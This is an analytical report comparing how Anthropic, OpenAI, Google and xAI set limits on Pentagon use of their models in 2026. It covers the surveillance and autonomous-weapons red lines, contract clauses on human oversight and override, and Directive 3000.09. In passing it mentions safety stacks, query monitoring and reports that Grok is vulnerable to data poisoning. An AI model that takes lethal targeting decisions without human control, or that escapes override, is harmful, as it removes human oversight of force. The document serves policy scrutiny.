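# How the military-use terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI compare with Anthropic's restrictions

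## Anthropic's two restrictions and the terms it refused

In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) negotiated with four American AI developers over how the military may use their models. They were Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The Pentagon wanted each company to accept a clause allowing the military "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without a human decision. The Pentagon rejected the exceptions, and the other three companies signed their own agreements.

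People on both sides call such an exception a red line, meaning a use that a company will not permit even if it is legal. One company's red line does little to restrain a customer who can buy from its competitors. If every leading developer keeps the same red line, it becomes a common minimum that the military cannot avoid by changing supplier. Whether the rivals' agreements removed a common minimum depends on what Anthropic asked for and what it turned down. Much of the contract text is secret, so the evidence ranges from sworn court filings down to anonymous accounts in newspapers.

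### The July 2025 agreements and the classified networks

All four companies began on equal terms. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to them on 14 July 2025. CDAO (2025) described each award as worth up to $200 million and intended for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering a single question.

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief the Pentagon on the risks of upcoming models, and to play through scenarios with its staff. The Pentagon could also brief them on missions and threats. All four agreements listed "autonomous systems" among the areas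 in which the models should improve, and Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such terms cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because it also covers drones that fly themselves but wait for a person to approve the strike, and Anthropic has never objected to those.

The prototype agreements did not put all four companies' models on the same networks. The Pentagon keeps secret material, including intelligence reports and war plans, on its own classified networks, so a limit on surveillance or weapons matters most there. Many of these networks are "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet. The unclassified networks carry office work, including "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025)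 reported that GenAI.mil, a platform for the whole military workforce, opened on the unclassified networks on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

Until early 2026 Claude was the only leading model on classified networks, mostly because of a business partnership. Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* explains that Palantir, a data analytics company, already had approval for classified work, and Anthropic agreed to build Claude into Palantir's systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents, in March 2025. Anthropic dates its work on classified networks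 to June 2024. The Pentagon's security agency also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In mid-February 2026 the other three companies' models were still working only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. All three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users when the Pentagon used their models.

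Claude Gov's terms were looser than the civilian product's but still restricted its use. A government addendum to Anthropic's usage policy allowed customers to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, for example, which civilian customers may not do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, swore that since March 2025 the addendum had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both disputed uses. This is Anthropic's description of the clause rather than its text, though the U.S. District Court found no sign that the Pentagon had objected to the policy before the dispute.

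Anthropic also had technical controls. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists them, partly from private sources. Claude Gov was trained to refuse some requests. Classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers, could block or flag others. Anthropic employees with security clearances, known as forward-deployed engineers, worked alongside the military users and could monitor queries. Together, such layers are called a "safety stack".

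Anthropic relies heavily on what its customer promises in writing, because it can see little of how the military uses its models. Its head of public-sector business swore that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on an air-gapped classified system, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

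### What Anthropic would not permit, and why

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published both restrictions on 26 February 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). They cover "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not define mass domestic surveillance, and the phrase has no settled meaning in US law, but it roughly means monitoring or profiling people inside the United States in bulk. The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called the two restrictions "narrow exceptions" to the company's support for all lawful national-security uses.

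Amodei endorsed foreign intelligence work, cyber operations, operational planning and partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine.

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some answers are confidently false. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit on 9 March, adds that the company never trained or tested Claude for lethal use without human oversight. Amodei also argued that such weapons cannot be trusted to exercise the judgment of professional troops, and that the guardrails the weapons would need do not exist yet.

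Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is based on a judgment about current models. Amodei wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered joint research to make them more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not taken up. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, concluded that his stance is less principled than it looks, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. She has a point, because better models could overturn that judgment. However, a contract signed in 2026 would need the same prohibition whether the objection was temporary or permanent.

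Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerns the law, so it would apply even if the model were perfectly reliable. US agencies can buy data such as phone locations and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but Amodei worries that AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population, while the rules date from a time when nobody could read that much material. To the extent that such surveillance is legal, he wrote, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". He conceded, then, that some of what Anthropic wants to forbid is lawful, which means a clause allowing all lawful uses would allow it.

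In court, Anthropic argued here too that Claude was not reliable enough, because it might retrieve far more information than its user intended and accidentally break civil-liberties law. This is the weaker of the company's two grounds, since better engineering could fix the problem.

### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

The demand was general policy before it led to a dispute with Anthropic. In the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He argued in the same memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Three days later he said in a speech that the department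 would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

The main argument against Anthropic's restrictions is about authority. Under the Constitution, the president commands the armed forces and Congress makes the laws that bind them. The Constitution gives no such role to a supplier, and nobody elected the people who write its terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The point is serious, and Amodei accepted part of it when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But it shows only that the Pentagon may decide what to buy, not that a company must sell without conditions. Anthropic said it would help with an orderly move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court noted that everyone in the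 case, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to drop Claude for a vendor that would allow all lawful uses.

An unnamed senior official also raised a practical complaint, telling Axios that both categories have considerable grey area and that the military cannot work with a tool that might block a task unexpectedly or whose maker wants to negotiate case by case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The court read this as an offer to waive the restrictions in particular cases, and found no evidence that Anthropic sought any wider say in operations. Even on that reading, an officer might have to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation, so the Pentagon's objection is understandable.

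The facts of a second episode are less clear. The same official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical matters.

Officials also said that the Pentagon did not want to do the things the restrictions prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the Pentagon is "not the FBI". If that were the full explanation, a written promise would have restricted the Pentagon very little, but the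 drafts the two sides exchanged suggest that they meant different things by surveillance.

### The text on the table in February

Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in the autumn of 2025. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon then widened its demand to every current and future use of Claude and sent partial contract language. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until the evening of Friday 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps a firm out of defence contracts, or compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Common Dreams, citing CBS News, reported that a "best and final offer" followed on Wednesday night. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the new language came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario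 Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

Michael himself disclosed part of that legalese, a clause on human oversight that TheZvi reproduced. The Pentagon would affirm that it will ensure "appropriate human oversight" and will "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", with the words "as appropriate" at the end. Anthropic's lawyers regarded those two words as a loophole. If commanders feared that an enemy could seize the override, they might reasonably decide that an override was not appropriate for that system, and the promise would then require nothing.

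The word "appropriate" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A drafter could therefore have copied the standard in good faith. But the Pentagon sets and interprets that standard and can revise it, so it is not the kind of limit Anthropic wanted.

Only unnamed sources describe what happened to the clause. One person familiar with the talks told The Atlantic, for *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, that both the surveillance and weapons pledges had such qualifiers, and that on the Friday morning Anthropic heard that the Pentagon would make a major concession. According to The Decoder's summary of the account, the concession was to remove the qualifiers. TheZvi, again drawing partly on private sources, wrote more cautiously that the Pentagon would drop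 "at least most" of them.

According to The Decoder's summary of The Atlantic's account, Anthropic also considered and rejected a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. The company reasoned that drones can connect to a distant data centre, so a model in Virginia can still make the decisions on a battlefield. By this reasoning, the restriction applies to the decision to attack, wherever the model runs.

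Anthropic fought hard over the contract's wording even though it had its own safety stack. TheZvi's explanation is that both sides believed the wording determined what the safety stack was allowed to block. Under a contract that grants all lawful uses without exceptions, a company could be in breach if it built its model to refuse a lawful request. The company may build in that refusal if the contract lists an exception for it. He added that this legal theory may be wrong.

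By Friday afternoon the dispute had narrowed to data about Americans. The fullest account, *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes of the New York Times, relies on a dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the negotiations. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic eavesdropping service, use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence. According to TheZvi, it had not offered this before. In return, the company wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and analyse that data in bulk, including phone locations and web browsing. The Atlantic also lists search histories, chatbot queries and credit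 card transactions, which analysts could cross-reference. Circlo, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete a limit on "analysis of bulk acquired data", which appears to be the same disagreement.

If these accounts are accurate, they explain how Parnell could call mass surveillance illegal while his colleagues insisted on the bulk data. Buying the records is lawful, so the Pentagon doesn't count analyzing them as illegal mass surveillance, but Anthropic sees it as the central case. People on both sides told Frenkel and colleagues that the parties were only a few words apart, but those words covered most of the surveillance that Anthropic's red line was meant to prevent.

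TheZvi inferred that the parties had probably already found acceptable wording on weapons, but Anthropic's statement that evening still described an impasse over both exceptions. A deal also faced obstacles other than wording. Michael already had the framework of an agreement with OpenAI, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products while the two sides were still talking. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

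The other three developers agreed to classified use in this order:

- **23 February 2026:** xAI
- **27 February 2026:** OpenAI, a few hours after Anthropic's deadline passed
- **2 March 2026:** OpenAI announces an amendment to its agreement
- **Late April 2026:** Google

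## xAI: all lawful uses with no published limits

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before OpenAI or Google did and, as far as anyone outside the deal can tell, added nothing to it. Its agreement is therefore the baseline: the permission clause on its own, with no known company restriction attached.

Officials rather than xAI disclosed the deal. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted a senior administration official as saying that one of Anthropic's three rivals was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and cited a second source who identified the company as xAI. On 23 February a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that the company had accepted the all-lawful-use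 standard.

xAI did not respond to Axios on either occasion. Its own public statements are older and vaguer. In July 2025 it said that it would build custom models for national-security customers, available in classified environments, as Fortune (2025) reported. Musk did comment on the dispute, but only to attack Anthropic, which he said "hates Western Civilization", in a post quoted in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. Neither he nor xAI is known to have named a lawful military use that Grok's terms forbid.

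The lack of published limits doesn't prove the contract has none, because the contract is secret. The Intercept found no section on oversight in the xAI papers it obtained, but by September the government had not handed over xAI's classified-network agreement, where such a section would most likely be. That agreement could contain a qualified promise about human oversight like the one the Pentagon offered Anthropic.

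xAI's contract is unlikely to contain a restriction that goes further than the law, though. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, and officials were telling reporters that they would not compromise on it. They were also citing xAI's acceptance while pressing Anthropic to drop its exceptions, which would have made little sense if xAI had quietly won the same ones. xAI's silence about any limits is weaker evidence, because Musk has mocked his rivals' approach to safety as "woke" and would have little reason to advertise a limit even if he had one.

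### What the clause leaves in force

Under an unqualified clause, the Pentagon must still obey statutes and the Constitution, and its staff must follow its own directives. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a newsletter post by a former CIA lawyer, inrearkansas, examines how much these rules forbid. The lawyer is openly hostile to the Pentagon's current leadership, but the legal points don't depend on that.

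Few statutes limit which weapons the military may use. The lawyer's examples cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and mines, not AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, citing the Congressional Research Service (Warren, 2026).

The Constitution is vaguer. Someone could argue that it requires a human officer to direct every weapon because it makes the president commander in chief, but no court has ruled on this, and the Pentagon is unlikely to limit itself because of a hypothetical reading. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, is more relevant to surveillance, but it has not stopped agencies from buying bulk data.

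Directives are the least secure of these limits because the Pentagon can rewrite them. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to change Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. It is also unclear whether a use that breaks a directive would be "unlawful" under the contract, since a directive is department policy, not an act of Congress.

Under this clause, the Pentagon is the first to decide whether a particular use is lawful. During the dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon official said, "Legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user," according to TechCentral.ie. Holding a buyer responsible for obeying the law is normal, but much of the relevant law is unsettled. National-security cases seldom reach a judgment, so lawyers have few precedents, and fewer still for a new technology.

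Some of the lawyer's examples are deliberately extreme. In one, the military places autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader if the drones determine that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but also thinks government lawyers could make a respectable case that it's legal. Another example is closer to the dispute over bulk data. The Pentagon could use AI to combine commercial databases and drone footage into a profile of every undocumented immigrant in the country. The lawyer is sure that this would violate the Fourth Amendment if the targets were citizens, but unsure whether courts would protect immigrants in the same way.

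The lawyer concludes from this that a use which is only arguably illegal does not breach a lawful-use clause. Strictly, that goes too far, because if a court later held the use illegal, the contract would never have allowed it. But the conclusion holds in practice, because the Pentagon can act on its own lawyers' opinion until a court rules.

A court ruling is hard to get because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. That is difficult before any attack has taken place and may be nearly impossible for someone who doesn't know that a classified system has profiled them. A judge may also find the case premature or treat it as a war powers question for the elected branches. Congress could settle matters faster by passing a statute. A contractual restriction gives a company grounds to object to a lawful use without a ruling or a statute, and xAI appears to have given up those grounds.

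### A usage policy that would forbid most of warfare

xAI does publish rules for Grok's users, and on paper they are far stricter than Anthropic's two exceptions. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August and carries a new company name because xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It has no clause on military use. It does tell users not to "critically harm" human life, destroy property, engage in espionage or develop weapons of mass destruction. It also prohibits high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety or legal rights. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, had the same bans on harming life and destroying property.

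Read literally, these rules would forbid using Grok to help with an ordinary airstrike that a human had planned and approved. The Pentagon and xAI cannot read them that way, since the Pentagon uses Grok in a targeting programme. Either the classified agreement overrides the public policy, or both sides take "harm" to mean unlawful harm. In either case, the rules add no restriction beyond the lawful-use clause.

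xAI's ordinary terms for federal customers hint at what it might have kept. The June 2025 *Enterprise Customer Agreement* requires a government buyer to follow the usage policy, and xAI may suspend access immediately if the customer's use raises suspicion of misuse or illegal activity. But it also requires xAI to keep performing while a formal dispute with a federal agency is pending, and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the government official in charge of the contract. So even under its ordinary terms, xAI might have to keep providing the service while its objection was being resolved.

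Those terms cover an online service that xAI hosts and are separate from the classified contract. A right to suspend access would be of little use on an air-gapped network if xAI, like Anthropic, cannot reach its model there.

### The drone-swarm contest

xAI's conduct offers some evidence of where it stands. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software to control swarms of drones by voice. The organisers were the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and a new autonomous-warfare group under US Special Operations Command, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. A commander would speak an order, and the software would turn it into instructions that many drones carry out together, in the air or at sea, as DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M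 drone challenge* (2026) explains.

SpaceX and xAI together entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The article called this a departure for Musk, who had been among those arguing against making "new tools for killing people".

OpenAI took a smaller part in the drone swarm trial. It joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, and its technology would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions. The technology would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). No comparable limit on the Musk companies' part is publicly known.

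Entering the drone swarm contest doesn't show that a company has no objection to fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic, the company with the firmest objection, also submitted a proposal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that it did so in the middle of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Google also entered, then withdrew in February. Axios had wrongly reported at the time that xAI was the only leading AI developer to bid in its own right. A swarm that follows a commander's spoken order may still leave the decision to attack with a person, depending on what the order is and how much the drones work out for themselves. xAI's bid does show that it was willing to build software for weapons, which is consistent with a contract that has no exceptions but doesn't prove that xAI has one.

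### From GenAI.mil to targeting

Grok reached the military's classified networks before it reached GenAI.mil, the office platform where it was supposed to launch first. The Pentagon signed an agreement in December 2025 to add Grok to GenAI.mil and planned to launch it in early 2026 with access to live posts from Musk's social network X, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January Hegseth promised that it would go live "later this month", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It launched on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

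The Department of War gave market research and supply-chain management as typical uses of Starshield AI's Grok for Government. A lawful-use clause hardly matters for work like that. One person told Axios that people on the unclassified systems are mostly trying to produce PowerPoint slides more quickly.

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February, so the Department of War's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX rather than xAI among its eight companies. The announcement covers the Pentagon's two highest security levels for cloud systems, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use", and mentions no restrictions for any of the companies.

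The most detailed account of Grok's classified work comes from an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres, and in June the Justice Department took the company's side. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) reports that the department called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, supported the department's position by stating that Grok was one of four models supporting "mission-critical operations" on Secret and Top-Secret networks.

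Stanley also swore that Grok was in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. He said that Maven's software had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. In the quoted testimony, he credits the strikes to Maven and not specifically to Grok, though *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War, treats the testimony as proof of its headline. Maven originally ran on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that Claude was still in use for the war. Stanley was trying to persuade a judge that Grok was indispensable, so he had no reason to play down its role, yet Grok's exact task in those strikes remains unknown. His testimony is good evidence that Grok works inside a targeting system, but not that it selects targets without a person.

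### Doubts about Grok's reliability

Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. An unqualified lawful-use clause also leaves that judgment to the Pentagon, and officials have raised more pointed concerns about Grok than about any other model. Warren (2026) collected these concerns, mostly from the Wall Street Journal, in a letter to Hegseth on 15 March. The National Security Agency found security problems in Grok during a classified review that it did not find in other models. People who had tested Grok for the government said it was more vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model relies on. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety and then stepped down, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought.

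Warren also listed Grok's public failures, including antisemitic posts and sexual images of children. These failures are poor evidence of how a separate government version performs on a classified network. The agency findings are more relevant, but the public knows of them only through unnamed people and a newspaper.

Because xAI accepts every lawful use, the suppliers' terms share no minimum restrictions, but the Pentagon benefits from xAI's terms only if Grok is good enough to do the work. In February officials did not consider Grok as advanced or as reliable as Claude, and they admitted that replacing Claude with it would be difficult, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. By June, if Stanley's testimony is right, Grok was doing at least some of that work.

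Warren asked for a copy of the xAI agreement by 30 March, along with any safeguards against mistaken targeting and details of how the Pentagon had tested the model. When she wrote again in July, the Pentagon had given no details of its AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She requested answers by 20 July, but the Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from a single senator.

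## OpenAI's wording on autonomous weapons

OpenAI gave the Pentagon the same basic permission as xAI, use for "all lawful purposes", but added conditions and published some of them. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which appeared on 28 February, the day after the deal, lists OpenAI's three red lines and quotes part of the contract. The red line on weapons is unconditional: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause, however, bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

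The prohibition therefore depends on other rules. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause allows an OpenAI model to direct it, although the red line would not. OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, but the new language covers only surveillance.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The passage opens by permitting use for all lawful purposes, provided it is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an analysis for the AI company Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) find that these qualifications add almost nothing. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", operational requirements are whatever the Pentagon's operations require, and the military could probably set the safety protocols itself. The protocols may constrain the military slightly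 more than that, because "well-established" suggests rules that already exist, although the clause doesn't name any.

The word "independently" appears in the clause but not in the red line. A model that proposes a target for an officer to approve is not directing the weapon independently, so the Pentagon may use it that way, as it could have under Anthropic's terms. The clause is less clear about a model that picks and attacks targets while an officer watches a screen and can stop it. Directive 3000.09 classes such a weapon as autonomous, but a government lawyer could still argue that a supervised model isn't acting independently.

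"Direct" is also vague. It presumably covers choosing a weapon's target or telling the weapon to fire. It may not cover analysing the images that a separate program then uses to choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS presents this as a change to the definition, so under the present rules the Pentagon might say that a language model sending targets to drones from a data centre is not part of the weapon.

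The published text doesn't define "autonomous weapons" either, so the obvious definition to use is the directive's. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies the term to a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon that searches for and attacks any tank of that model is therefore autonomous.

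This distinction depends partly on what the Pentagon intends. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so a weapon that could choose its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI in weapons.

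The prohibition depends on the words "requires human control", but the directive never uses the phrase "human control". It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Read literally, then, the directive never triggers the prohibition. That reading is probably too harsh, since courts prefer interpretations that give each part of a contract some effect, and the parties presumably meant the clause to cover something. "Human control" would then have to mean whatever human involvement the directive does require, which is not a precise standard. Lushenko, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, said that both human control and human judgment are open to interpretation, and that some people argue designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon itself.

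### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sets out an approval procedure. It requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, but it doesn't specify when they must do so. Officials who review a weapon look at the "planning and employment processes" as well as its controls. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and then releases the weapon, may therefore have exercised enough judgment without seeing the individual target.

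The testing rules are more demanding. The Pentagon must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further operator input. Before the weapon enters service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

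These tests partly answer Amodei's argument that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. If he is right, a test run honestly should keep the models out. However, under the directive's glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. The Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, holds the research post. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces Michael. The reviewers check the testing, the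 safeguards against failure and the opportunities for human judgment, and Pentagon lawyers must review the weapon's legality.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the general requirements on human judgment and testing still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces a provision on giving notice of such waivers. Notice would make a waiver easier to discover but wouldn't prevent it.

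The directive does not require a person to approve each strike or ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He added that it doesn't cover early laboratory research. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. An article in the legal publication Lawfare pointed out that misunderstanding of the policy is common even inside the Pentagon.

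The 2012 version of the directive did not require a "human in the loop" either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons, found that the 2023 revision did not radically change the original policy.

### When the clause would apply

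The clause would probably apply if a military unit took a weapon approved as semi-autonomous and let an OpenAI model choose the targets. The directive requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval, and forbids them to make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without the senior review. It also defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one where "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets. These rules are the closest the directive comes to requiring human control, and OpenAI would have a good argument that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

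xAI would have a weaker argument in the same case, because its only known condition is that the use be lawful. OpenAI's clause lists "Department policy" beside law and regulation, so a breach of policy can be a breach of contract even if no statute forbids the use. This is a real improvement on xAI's known terms.

The improvement lasts only until the Pentagon approves the weapon. Suppose engineers build a drone swarm in which an OpenAI model picks targets within an area and period set by a commander. Pentagon policy allows the swarm if the tests succeed and the senior officials decide that the commander exercises appropriate judgment. The policy does not then require a person to choose or approve the individual targets, so OpenAI's clause allows the swarm too. Anthropic's restriction would still forbid it. The officials who approve the weapon also work for the Pentagon, the customer whose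 conduct the clause is supposed to limit.

The clause is weaker still in cyberspace, where the directive doesn't apply. A model that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would not violate the directive, so OpenAI would need to find another rule that required human control.

OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". But in a dispute over weapons, OpenAI would have to argue that the Pentagon had misread its own policy. The key word in that policy is "appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers objected to in February.

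OpenAI asks whether the deal will enable autonomous weapons and answers "No". This wording alone would not justify that answer, but OpenAI also cites its safety stack, its staff and the cloud-only deployment. It says cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would have to run the model on the weapon itself.

### High-stakes decisions

OpenAI's third red line, which has no counterpart among Anthropic's two, forbids using OpenAI's technology for "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI's example is a "social credit" system, which would score people and reward or punish them accordingly. OpenAI presents this third red line as a sign that its limits go further than Anthropic's.

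The contract wording again depends on other rules. The Pentagon may not use the model to "assume" other high-stakes decisions (presumably, to take them over from a person) if a human has to approve them "under the same authorities". That phrase most naturally means the law, regulation and Department policy mentioned earlier in the same sentence of the contract. Howard and Versweyveld connect it to "lawful purposes" instead, but this makes little practical difference. On either reading, the model may make a high-stakes decision unless some rule reserves it for a human.

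This condition concerns human approval rather than control, which makes it easier to apply because government rules often name the official who must sign something. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could not hand that approval to an OpenAI model. The deputy secretary could not let a model grant the waiver, either.

The clause restricts social credit systems much less. It would forbid an automated scoring system only if a law, regulation or policy required a person to approve the decisions. Even then, the model could calculate the scores and recommend penalties as long as an official approved them. An official who signs hundreds of recommendations a day may not examine any of them closely, but the published wording requires only the approval that the other rules require. Other laws might make such a system illegal, in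 which case xAI's terms would forbid it too.

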